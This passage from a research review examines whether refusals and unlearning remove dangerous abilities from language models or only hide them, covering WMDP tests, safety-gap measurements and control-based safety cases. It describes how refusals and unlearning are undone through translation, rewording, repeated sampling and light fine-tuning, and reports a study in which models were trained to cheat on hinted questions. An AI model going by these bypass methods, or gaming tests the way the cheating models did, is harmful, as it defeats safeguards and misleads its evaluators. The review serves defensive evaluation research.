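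Lee and colleagues' control argument includes the premises that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous abilities, and that nobody will steal its weights. An argument that relies on refusals needs both premises too. Clymer and colleagues instead treat good behaviour, including resistance to prompts designed to get past refusals, as evidence of trustworthiness.

### How a low score turns into "cannot"

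The simplest way a report can confuse readers is by giving one score without explaining how the model came to have it. A model that scored 25% on WMDP may never have learned the material, or it may have gone through unlearning. To tell which, readers need to know how the model was trained and the results of any attempt to restore the ability.

The word "capability" can mislead when it refers to a product instead of a model. A chatbot without internet access can't send emails, but the model inside it may be able to write and send them once someone connects it to an email program. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case (2026)* describes a related problem in a safety case that Google DeepMind published for one of its models. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. If it included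 the guardrails, the inability claim might depend on them, but an inability argument is supposed to hold without them.

Evaluators may also test the version that refuses. Testing this version before release is the right way to find out what customers will encounter, but it is a mistake to use the results as evidence of what the model could do without its refusal training.

A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when a model with the ability would have been more likely to pass. Suppose reviewers start with a 50% probability that a model has the ability, and a model without it would fail the test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would refuse, and so also fail 95% of the time, a failure leaves the probability at 50%. If the testers first undo the refusals and fine-tune the model well enough that a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a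 failure lowers the probability that it has the ability to about 10%.

The reviewers of the DeepMind case tried a formal analysis of this kind to judge how strongly the test results supported the claims of inability. They found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, though its outputs were not directly useful. The numbers above are invented, and real testers would have trouble estimating how often a model with a hidden ability would fail the tests. They could still say whether they had tried to get past the refusals, which is often the most important thing to know.

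### The two claims written out

If a developer writes that its model "cannot give meaningful help with making a virus more transmissible", the claim could be about the model's willingness or its ability. The table gives an invented example of each kind of claim and the evidence needed to support it.

| | Willingness | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Twenty virologists spent 400 hours trying to get help from the model through our website, with refusals and filters in place, and got nothing usable. | With its refusals undone, the model scored no more than 35% on our virology tasks, even with the best prompts we found and further training on up to 10,000 expert answers. We think it would need 70% to help a novice. |
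| Evidence needed | Who tried, for how long and with what methods; whether customers can fine-tune the model; how the developer protects the weights | Results for a version that does not refuse; several training recipes; a check that these recipes recover an ability known to be present; reasons for trusting the tasks and the 70% threshold |
| What would overturn it | A prompt that gets past the safeguards | A better prompt or training recipe that reaches 70% |

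The willingness claim applies only to people who use the website. If the developer publishes the weights, the 400 hours of testing provide little evidence of what someone could get from a copy of the model. The ability claim also applies to someone with a copy, as long as they train it on no more than 10,000 examples, though a determined attacker might use more.

Neither claim implies that the developer removed an ability the model used to have. Showing that would require comparing the model with one that was never trained on the relevant material. The claim that the model lacks the ability may still be enough for a release decision if the model scores well below 70% and the developer has tried hard to raise the score.

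### When suppression may be enough

A developer with a closed model may not need to claim that the model lacks an ability. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case must show that the system is safe enough in its setting, and a system with a suppressed ability and a good filter can meet that standard. Clymer and colleagues would call this a control argument. It requires that the weights are secure, that the developer has put restrictions in place, and that neither users nor the model can evade them. Their restatement of one developer's security standard is similar. Under it, a system is probably safe if it cannot replicate on its own, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors the system well enough.

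A model can be safe even if it still has a dangerous ability, but the developer has to state the conditions under which this holds. If the safety case instead describes the model as unable, reviewers have less reason to ask how well the company protects the weights or whether customers can fine-tune the model. This mistake could become dangerous if the company later published the weights and reused the same safety case. The argument would fail even though the model had not changed, and the company could not take the release back.

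Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on the claim that a model lacks dangerous abilities, partly because developers were already testing for them. They thought this was unlikely to remain the main argument in the long run, because improving systems would eventually cross the danger thresholds, and developers would then have to argue that the models' abilities would not cause unacceptable harm. Clymer and colleagues think that a system able to automate half of cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities. Both groups expect arguments based on control and trustworthiness to become more important, though Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that these arguments did not yet have well-established methods.

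*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions (2026)* supports this expectation. It examines a safety case that takes Google DeepMind's inability argument and adds control measures. It concludes that many of the objections would defeat the inability argument on its own but matter less with the control measures, and that there is a strong case for dropping the inability argument.

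This expectation is strongest for abilities that come with general competence, such as planning or programming. A developer might still keep a very capable model ignorant of a narrow subject by filtering its training data, and an inability argument about that subject could last longer. But a more capable model may learn the missing subject faster, so the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning tests on each new model.

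## Tests that only put questions to the model

The simplest way to find out what a model can do is to ask it questions and mark the answers. This doesn't require access to the weights, so outsiders can test closed models too. If the model does well on a representative set of questions, it has the ability, as long as the questions require the knowledge they are meant to test. If it does badly, it may not know the subject, but it may also have refused or needed a different prompt.

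Refusals can lower a model's score on a multiple-choice test only if the software grades the text the model writes. Software that instead compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D always gets an answer, so the two methods can give one model very different scores on the same questions.

### Asking an unlearned model in other ways

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, studied how much the wording of a question matters after unlearning. They tried to make each of two open models, Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), forget either Wikipedia's biology articles or the material covered by WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They used two methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU runs gradient ascent on the forget set while keeping the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary text.

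They looked for versions that scored below 20% on the unwanted subject and above 50% on MMLU. A score below 20% is already suspicious, because a model that had lost its knowledge of biology but still answered every question would score about 25% by guessing. One of these models scored 3%, so it must have either left most questions unanswered or avoided the right answers.

Doshi and Stickland then asked the questions in about forty other ways. Some prompts began with five solved questions from an unrelated subject, such as physics or law. Others reworded the question, for instance as a poem or in everyday vocabulary, or translated it into one of eleven languages. None of these prompts adds any biological information, so they would count as reasonable under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of having an ability.

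They summarize the result as a more than tenfold rise in accuracy from worked examples or simple rewording. In their detailed results, the only two rises that large come from translating the questions for Llama 3 after LLMU. Its biology score went from 3.0% to 37.4% in Hindi, and its cybersecurity score went from 1.0% to 17.8% in Farsi, still worse than guessing. The largest gain they list from five worked examples is 3.5-fold, from 7.4% to 25.9%. These ratios are large mainly because the starting scores are so low.

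Their results are more informative when split into how often the model answered and how often its answers were right. They include the overall score and the score on answered questions, and dividing the first by the second gives the share answered. The table shows this split for Llama 3 on WMDP's biology questions.

| Version of Llama 3 | Overall score | Share answered (calculated) | Score on answered questions |
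|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.0% | 100% | 71.0% |
| After LLMU, plain question | 3.0% | 5% | 59.4% |
| After LLMU, question in Hindi | 37.4% | 77% | 48.6% |
| After RMU, plain question | 10.8% | 36% | 29.6% |
| After RMU, five solved mathematics questions first | 21.3% | 70% | 30.4% |

After LLMU, the model answered only about one question in twenty, but it got most of those right. Translation made it answer far more often, and it was still right almost half the time, which is good evidence that a lot of the biology was still there. After RMU, the solved mathematics questions nearly doubled the share answered, but the answers were only a little better than guesses. Doshi and Stickland got the RMU model back to about its original score by training it on ordinary web text, so RMU had not removed the knowledge, although someone who had seen only the question results might reasonably conclude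 that it had.

About forty ways of asking failed to reveal knowledge that the model still had. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the unlearning methods teach a model something like a filter that makes it refuse, rather than removing the information. Their question tests support this for LLMU on Llama 3, but most of the support for RMU comes from the further training.

Taking the best of forty prompts also raises a score by luck. On average, a model that guesses on all 1,273 biology questions will score 25%, but its best score in forty independent attempts will be nearly 28%. Small gains over chance from a long list of prompts therefore mean little unless they recur on new questions.

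### Translated, indirect and repeated questions

Translation also had this effect on other models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews several studies that tested unlearned models in other languages. It concludes that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others, and can even reinforce harmful content in them. A developer who removes hazardous material and tests for it only in English could easily miss this.

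The form of the question matters too. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), from which Doshi and Stickland adapted some of their tests, examined a model whose developers had tried to make it forget the Harry Potter books. The gap between this model and the original shrank when the researchers switched to trivia questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested questions that take several steps of reasoning. For example, a model may no longer say where a certain person was born but still name the river that runs through that person's birthplace. The study found that such questions can recover supposedly unlearned facts, sometimes more easily than direct questions can.

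Most tests also ask each question once and have the model choose its most probable token at every step. Ordinary chatbots usually include some randomness, so a user can ask again and get a different answer. *Leak@k* (2025) criticizes earlier evaluations for averaging leaks over single answers when a determined user can keep trying. If a forgotten fact has probability p of appearing in any one answer, the chance that it appears at least once in k independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2%, a hundred tries will turn up the fact about 87% of the time.

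*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compares several unlearning methods under the same conditions and finds that good results on plainly worded questions do not ensure that a method resists deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that researchers have mostly used multiple-choice questions to measure the removal of abilities, and that this often overstates success because it ignores the model's free-form answers.

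Harder tests can also overstate what a model still knows. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some evaluations give the model a lot of new information and may re-teach it what it had forgotten. They propose that evaluators give the model as little information as possible during a test. In a virology test, solved physics questions satisfy this rule, but solved questions about closely related viruses might not, because the model could score better by learning from them.

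### Multiplying knowledge by compliance

Refusal and ignorance are easier to tell apart if testers measure them separately. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, do this for open models. They want to estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities", meaning its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in reply to harmful requests. Since a public test cannot safely ask for such instructions, they combine two safer measurements:

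effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × rate of compliance with harmful requests

The testers measure accuracy with the letter-probability method, so a model that would otherwise refuse still gets a score. To measure compliance, they had a language model write open-ended questions about attacks, including 283 on biological weapons, and kept those that a safety classifier judged unsafe. An automated judge decides whether each reply complies or refuses. The safety gap is the difference in the product of accuracy and compliance between the released model and a version whose refusals the testers have undone.

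A hypothetical model with 70% accuracy and 5% compliance has a product of 0.035. If someone undoes its refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the product rises to 0.665. A model with 25% accuracy reaches only 0.24 at the same compliance, all of it from guessing.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product | Product at 95% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject, refuses | 70% | 5% | 0.035 | 0.665 |
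| Knows nothing, refuses less often | 25% | 14% | 0.035 | 0.24 |

Before tampering, the two models have the same product, 0.035, though only one has learned the subject. Someone who saw only that number could not tell which factor was low, or whether undoing the refusals would make the model dangerous. Publishing both factors avoids this problem. Correcting for guessing also helps. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is s + 0.25(1 − s), so s = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. In the example, s is 0.6 for the model that knows the subject and zero for the other. With s in place of accuracy, their products at 95% compliance become 0.57 and zero.

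### How the gap changes with size

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found that it widens as models get larger. The table gives their biology results for Llama 3, where the testers undid the refusals with a little fine-tuning. Accuracy changed by no more than a percentage point, so the table shows it once. The last three columns are calculated from their rounded figures.

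| Parameters | Accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The accuracy column is the clearest evidence of suppression. The 8-billion-parameter model complied with almost none of the harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 73% of them afterwards, but its accuracy was 73% both times. Its refusals had hidden its knowledge without reducing it. Dombrowski and colleagues draw the same conclusion about Llama 3 as a whole, and add that testing only the released version is misleading when anyone can modify an open model.

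The product after fine-tuning rises with each increase in model size, but the gap dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with 18% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. The product after fine-tuning roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but nearly half of that increase comes from higher compliance. Some of the increase may be a side effect of the fine-tuning, which damaged the small model more. Its score on harmless trivia questions fell from 80% to 58%, while the largest model's fell from 97% to 92%.

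In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the gap for Qwen 2.5 models depends heavily on how often the released model refuses, so a small gap can mean that the model was unsafe from the start. As released, the versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters complied with about three-quarters of the harmful biology requests, which left little refusal to remove. Fine-tuning the smallest one on harmful examples lowered both its accuracy and its compliance, giving it a gap of about −0.15. The versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters initially refused about 80% of the time and had gaps of about 0.6.

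Multiplying two averages assumes that the questions a model will answer are no easier or harder for it than the ones it refuses. If a model has 50% accuracy and 50% compliance, the formula gives 0.25, but the true share of harmful requests it answers correctly could be anywhere from 0, if it complies only when it doesn't know the answer, to 0.5, if it complies only when it does. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the WMDP questions are harmless, so the product overstates the risk if models do worse on dangerous questions. They also note that they studied only two model families, whose developers had not tried to make the safeguards resist fine-tuning.

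### Scores that are too high

A score above 25% does not prove knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Models can also pick up on such patterns. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models only the four answers to each question, without the question, the models scored between 50% and 55%. One of them was trained on text collected no later than December 2023, before WMDP was public, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

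All three models got the same 405 questions right without seeing them. Independent guessing would have produced only about 20 such questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 and kept the remaining 868 as a stricter test. A model they had trained without safeguards scored 53% on the full set, 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest. Including the guessable questions had therefore raised its score by about ten points.

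The stricter set still shows the model four options to compare, so O'Brien and colleagues also made a version that hides the options and compares the probabilities the model gives the four answers. They adjust for length because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those whose answer is "Both A and C", and kept 1,076.

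The choice of test version matters for models that have never seen the material. One model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text scored about 40% on the full set and 35% on the stricter one, but 24% when it could not see the answer options. The 40% score looks like partial knowledge, while the 24% score looks like guessing. They also checked whether such models might do badly only because they had seen few multiple-choice tests. They gave a filtered model and the ordinary one extra training on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, filtered to keep out the unwanted biology. This raised both models' scores on the stricter set by about two points.

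A model with no biology knowledge left could reach the 30% score in the RMU results above by favouring longer answers. Doshi and Stickland's statistical test rules out only random guessing, for which 30% on roughly 900 answered questions is too high.

A well-unlearned model might also stay above 25% because the forget set may not cover many of the questions. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the correct answers to WMDP questions share any distinctive word with the texts that developers use as the forget set. For cybersecurity, only 46.1% did. The figure for biology was 92.9%, but many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore lose everything it learned from the forget set and still answer many of the questions from other training data. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this successful untraining but not successful unlearning.

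### When the safer model is the weaker one

A model can also give fewer harmful answers because it has become worse at answering in general. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of how fine-tuning affects safety should always measure its effect on capability too. They fine-tuned four small open models on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics and yes-or-no questions, then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. An automated judge, Llama Guard, assessed the replies.

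One comparison concerns SafeLoRA, a method meant to keep fine-tuning from eroding a model's safety training. It pulls the changes in the weights back towards the direction in which safety training moved them. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 68.46% of the test problems and gave harmful replies to 6.93% of the unsafe requests. The safest SafeLoRA version gave harmful replies to 2.50% of the requests but solved 49.73% of the problems. The model had solved 45.94% before any fine-tuning, so this version lost most of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning produced.

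Another SafeLoRA version of the same model solved 67.78% of the problems with 3.18% harmful replies, so nearly all of the safety gain was available with almost no loss of skill. Someone choosing by safety alone would have given up 18 points in mathematics to reduce harmful replies by less than one point. The results do not show that the loss of skill caused the fall in harmful replies, and SafeLoRA improved both measures on the same task for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. But a tester cannot tell from a safety score alone whether a model also lost skill when it became safer.

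Automated judges can also misclassify incompetent replies as unsafe. After fine-tuning on tasks with one-word or one-letter answers, some models replied this way to everything, including unsafe requests. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone cause harm. A better judge would have marked them safe, but the model would then have seemed well behaved when it had only lost the ability to write a proper answer.

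The conclusions also depended on the choice of questions. After the mathematics training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked much safer than the original on one collection of unsafe requests and less safe on another. Any measure of compliance could have this problem, including the one in the safety gap formula, which relies on one set of questions and one judge.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, alongside every safety score. They use a separate model to compute the perplexity of the replies, which helps identify gibberish. Doshi and Stickland instead computed each unlearned model's own perplexity on ordinary web pages. Zephyr's was 7.9 before unlearning and about 2.1 billion after LLMU had removed Wikipedia's biology. A model that predicts ordinary English that badly would do badly on a test of almost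 anything, so its score of 7.4% on biology is poor evidence that it has forgotten biology in particular.

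## Tests that train the model further

Doshi and Stickland's question tests missed biology knowledge that their RMU model still had. They recovered it only by training the model further on ordinary web text. Further training is the stronger test because it changes the weights, so it can undo a change that no prompt can bypass. But it can also teach the model new things, so if a virology score rises afterward, the model may have already had the knowledge or may have learned it from the training.

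The amount of further training a model needs to recover an ability doesn't settle whether the ability was removed or only suppressed, unless it can be compared with the amount needed by a model that was never trained on that ability. Training such a model is usually too expensive. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) instead uses training material that cannot contain the answers to the test.

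### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (It dates from 1948.) Suppose the true answer had been 1949, and the developer had trained the model and then unlearned the fact in exactly the same way. If the unlearning really removed the fact, the weights should come out no different, apart from the randomness of training. With Y as the answer, θ as the trained weights and U as the unlearning procedure, the requirement is

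I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If it is zero, someone who could examine every weight in the model would do no better than chance at guessing the year.

Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They collect facts that the model knows and that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help to work out that Pac-Man appeared in 1980. They unlearn all the facts, divide them into five groups, train the model on four and test it on the fifth. The training cannot teach the model the fifth group, so any of those facts that come back must have been in the weights already.

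Training a model on some unlearned facts can bring back others because the developer unlearned them all together. If the unlearning gave the model a general habit of answering such questions badly, training it to answer some of them well may undo the habit for the rest. If the unlearning had instead deleted each fact, training on some facts would not bring back the others.

Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. The facts from pretraining were the years of major twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and 785 WMDP questions that remained after Deeb and Roger discarded near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill. They split the questions into groups of 157. After unlearning,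 they trained the model on four groups (628 questions) and tested it on a fifth. They unlearned the facts as plain statements but used multiple-choice questions for the later training and testing, because unlearning should remove a fact in any format.

They also gave the original model the same further training, and compared the two:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after training ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same training

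For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, in versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retained material. The rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a model that knew nothing would still have a rate of 31%, and a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. With both scores corrected for guessing, the unlearned model would still know about 83% as many answers as the original.

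Making the unlearning stronger did not help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model lost much of its general usefulness, and its accuracy on material it was meant to retain fell to 25%. Further training still restored most of its accuracy on the dates of events.

Two checks support the design, one on a model without the facts and one on a model that still had them. In the first, Deeb and Roger gave invented names random years of birth, so that no birthday could be a clue to another. They trained a model that had never seen any of these birthdays on four of the groups, and its best score on the fifth was 31.2%. That is close to the 25% expected from guessing, especially as it is the highest of several attempts. In the second, they taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, then made it unlearn them by changing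 only the second half. The model must still have had the knowledge, since the unlearning never touched the layers that held it. Accuracy fell to 35%, and training on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

The never-trained check covered only the invented birthdays. For the other sets, the claim that the facts are independent rests on how the questions were chosen. That claim is weakest for WMDP's biology questions, where the longest answer is often the right one. Training on several hundred such questions could teach a model to pick long answers without teaching it any biology, which would inflate the recovery rate. The date questions don't have this problem because the years offered as answers are all the same length, and the recovery rate was at least 88% there too.

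The birthdays also produced the one clear exception. Deeb and Roger had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, close to what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They had recovered the birthdays in an earlier version of the experiment, but a reviewer's question led them to notice that some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and correcting this reversed the result. They recommend testing unlearning methods on knowledge from pretraining, because a method can look more thorough than it is when the model has only recently learned the facts.

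### Ten examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues compared unlearning with refusal training in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). They tested three modified versions of Zephyr; the original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. Two versions had undergone unlearning, one by RMU and the other by NPO. The third had been trained with DPO to prefer refusals on the same hazardous topics. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on ten examples from the retain set.

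| Method | Biology score after treatment | Score after ten further examples | Share of the lost points regained (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples unrelated, but they come from the retain set, which includes general biology. Even so, ten examples could not have taught the models the answers they went on to give. The RMU model gained 31.7 points, or about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273. All three models' MMLU scores changed by less than two points, so the gain was not a general improvement. After training on 1,000 examples from the same set, all three models recovered completely.

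The refusal-trained model had a low starting score even though Łucki and colleagues scored it by the probabilities of the answer letters, which gave the model no way to refuse. Their DPO training paired each hazardous question with a refusal as the preferred reply and the full correct option as the rejected one, so it lowered the probability of the correct answer as well as raising that of the refusal. Training refusals this way can produce a score close to guessing, and someone who knows only the score might conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

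Nobody could tell from these scores which of the models had been through a procedure meant to remove knowledge. All three models' scores fell to nearly the same level, and the refusal-trained model then regained more than the NPO model and less than the RMU model. Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods largely hide hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it. This weakens the argument for unlearning over refusal training, at least for open models. The inventors of RMU had already found that fine-tuning could undo it.

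The comparison covers one base model and one way of training refusals, so it does not rank the methods in general.

### Why harmless text brings facts back

Benign relearning is when harmless training material restores supposedly forgotten content. The obvious explanation is that the material covers a related topic, since general biology might lead a model back to virology. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, supported this by finding that material on closer topics restored more. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence structure matters more. They noticed that BLUR's sets of training material differed in size, so some models got more training than others. When they gave every model the same number of steps and took the best result, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, Latin filler text restored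 about as much as passages about Harry. This test measured how closely the wording of the answers matched the original model's, and that match might improve partly because a damaged model has started writing normal sentences again.

Their main experiment, which gives a cleaner result, uses TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They started with a Llama 2 model that had learned all 200 authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and tried to recover those ten authors' full names by training on two kinds of questions. One kind asked for other details about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for different authors' full names and was worded like the forgotten questions. In one comparison, training on questions about the same authors recovered no names in 47 steps. Training on the similarly worded questions recovered 80% of the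 names by step 23, though this fell to 70% by the end.

Yoon and colleagues then repeated the training on a model that had never seen the ten authors. This model produced none of the names at any step with either kind of material, so neither kind contained the answers, and the names that came back in the unlearned model had survived the unlearning. Łucki and colleagues had to infer this from the small number of examples, but the comparison with a model that never learned the names shows it directly.

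Answers in the forget set repeat a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", before giving the name. The researchers propose that unlearning can make the whole answer improbable by suppressing this phrase, while leaving the name largely unaffected. To test this, they supplied the phrase and let the model continue. It gave the right name about 90% of the time, without any further training. Training on questions in the same form restores the phrase, and the model then gives the name again. As a partial remedy, the researchers reworded the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, and the names stopped coming back once the unlearning had run for 50 steps.

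If the training material could not have supplied the answers, a successful recovery still shows that the model had kept them, whatever feature of the material brought them out. But these findings make a failed recovery much weaker evidence that the answers are gone. A tester who trained the model only on the ten authors' birthplaces and occupations would have recovered nothing, and might reasonably have concluded that the model had lost the names. Testers therefore need to vary the form of the training material as well as its subject.

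The result may also apply to Deeb and Roger's test on birthdays, which they unlearned as plain statements and tried to recover with multiple-choice questions. On Yoon and colleagues' account, this mismatch in format should make recovery harder. That could partly explain why so few birthdays were recovered, though this is conjecture. If so, the 88% recovery rate for facts from pretraining is more impressive, since those facts went through the same mismatch.

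Yoon and colleagues found a limit to the similarity between unlearning and refusal training when they compared two forms of refusal training, one of them DPO, with two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO. The refusal-trained models stopped giving the names sooner but recovered nearly all of them within a few steps of training, while the unlearned models recovered fewer. In Łucki and colleagues' tests, models trained with NPO also regained less than those trained with DPO, but models trained with RMU regained more. Unlearning can therefore be harder to undo than refusal training, depending on the method, even when it doesn't remove the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues also tested facts about invented authors, which are the kind of recently added facts that Deeb and Roger warn about.

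### Unlearning methods built to last

Several groups have responded by designing unlearning to survive further training. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments. Almost every method they tried made a model bad at the unwanted material, but retraining typically restored the ability immediately. The paper proposes a three-part method called MUDMAN.

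The method has three parts. The first simulates an attacker by training a copy of the model on the unwanted material during unlearning. It then works out which changes would make the copy worse at that material and applies them to the main model. The method's developers conjecture that ordinary unlearning only makes the relevant parts of a model dormant, and that training cannot erase parts while they are dormant. Retraining the copy reactivates them. The second part compares each proposed change to a weight with the change that would help the model on ordinary text, and discards the proposed change if the two go in opposite directions. The third part rescales the changes, which otherwise shrink as unlearning proceeds.

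Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN beats TAR, an earlier method for resisting tampering, by 40%. When they removed each part in turn, they found that discarding the conflicting changes accounted for most of the improvement. The experiments have several limits:

- The largest model had about a billion parameters.
- They left out TAR's first stage to make the methods comparable, so the 40% is a lead over a reduced version of it.
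- With no unlearning at all, the model in their WMDP biology test scored 43.5% after retraining. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so there was little demonstrable knowledge to remove.

The way Sondej and colleagues chose the settings is also a problem. For each method, an automated search ran hundreds of trials and favoured the settings that did best after one fixed round of retraining, so the methods could adapt to the same recipe used to test them. Siddiqui and colleagues report that models trained against simulated attackers often give way when the attack changes slightly, and this applies directly here. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that they tested recovery only by ordinary fine-tuning, and suggest using Deeb and Roger's test to settle whether their method removes abilities or just makes them harder to recover.

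Gradient sealing aims to stop a model from learning the unwanted material after release, whether or not it knew the material before. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the functions inside each layer that let signals through or hold them back. When the input to one of these functions is strongly negative, small changes to the input hardly change the output. Training adjusts weights in proportion to how much the output would change, so it barely adjusts the weights that feed into that function. The developer first trains a throwaway copy of the model on some of the unwanted material to see which of these functions become more active. The developer then returns to the original weights and trains the model so that the inputs to those functions become strongly negative on such material.

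They tested the method on WMDP with the same Zephyr model that Łucki and colleagues used, giving the defender and the attacker different documents. After 125 steps of retraining, the undefended model scored 65.36% on the biology questions and the sealed model scored 34.13%. RMU, the best older method, scored 34.83%, less than a point worse, and did slightly better on both of their other biology measures. On the cybersecurity questions, the sealed model scored 30.23%, the next best method 31.08%, and the undefended model 43.83%.

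The RMU figure is hard to reconcile with Łucki and colleagues' results. They raised an RMU version of the same base model to 61.6% by retraining it on ten examples of material it was supposed to keep. Li, Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 examples of the hazardous subject matter and reached only 34.83%. The two groups used different RMU models, and one may have been much more resistant to retraining than the other. Or the retraining in the sealing study may have been too weak to bring out the knowledge left in the models, in which case the sealed model's 34.13% would also be a poor guide to what a more determined attacker could recover.

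The tests on facts a model had never learned used TOFU's invented authors and measured how readily each model could complete the answers after retraining. The method came first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons, but one of its failures is important. When the attacker's questions differed from the defender's, sealing did not protect the largest Qwen model, which has 9 billion parameters. After five rounds of retraining, the sealed version scored 92.85 and the undefended version 90.92. When the attacker and defender had the same questions, the sealed version scored 45.08. The 92.85 score is more relevant because a developer who publishes an open model cannot know in advance what data others will train it on.

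The developer of an open model wants it to resist retraining, but resistance is not evidence of forgetting, as the hardened model in the invented virology example illustrates.

### When the suppressed thing is a habit

Developers also want to suppress tendencies that need no special skill, such as cheating or giving harmful advice. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave, corrected them and then tested whether further training brought the misbehaviour back. In one experiment, they taught a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints in the prompt. If a hint claimed that a senior researcher had said the answer was E, for example, the model chose E even though E was wrong. They measured cheating as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without the hint but answered wrongly,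 as the hint suggested, with it.

The researchers corrected the model in several ways. Ordinary fine-tuning used examples of honest reasoning that ignored the hint. A reinforcement-learning method called GRPO rewarded the model for right answers and penalized it for the planted ones. Their own method, PEARL, adds to GRPO by starting some of the model's practice answers partway through a cheating answer, so that it learns to recover from a bad start. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. It cheated 26.1% of the time before any of this training and 70.3% after it was trained to cheat.

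| Correction | Cheating after correction | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The last column doesn't show whether the habit returned or the model learned it again, because the training data demonstrated the cheating. A rough comparison is still possible. He and colleagues had created the cheating with 2,000 examples, four-fifths of them with hints, which took the original model to 70.3%. The corrected models reached at most 36.3% after 2,000 examples, so they seem to have taken up cheating less readily than the original did, if the other training settings were similar. Correction may have done more than hide the habit, by teaching the models to treat hints as unreliable.

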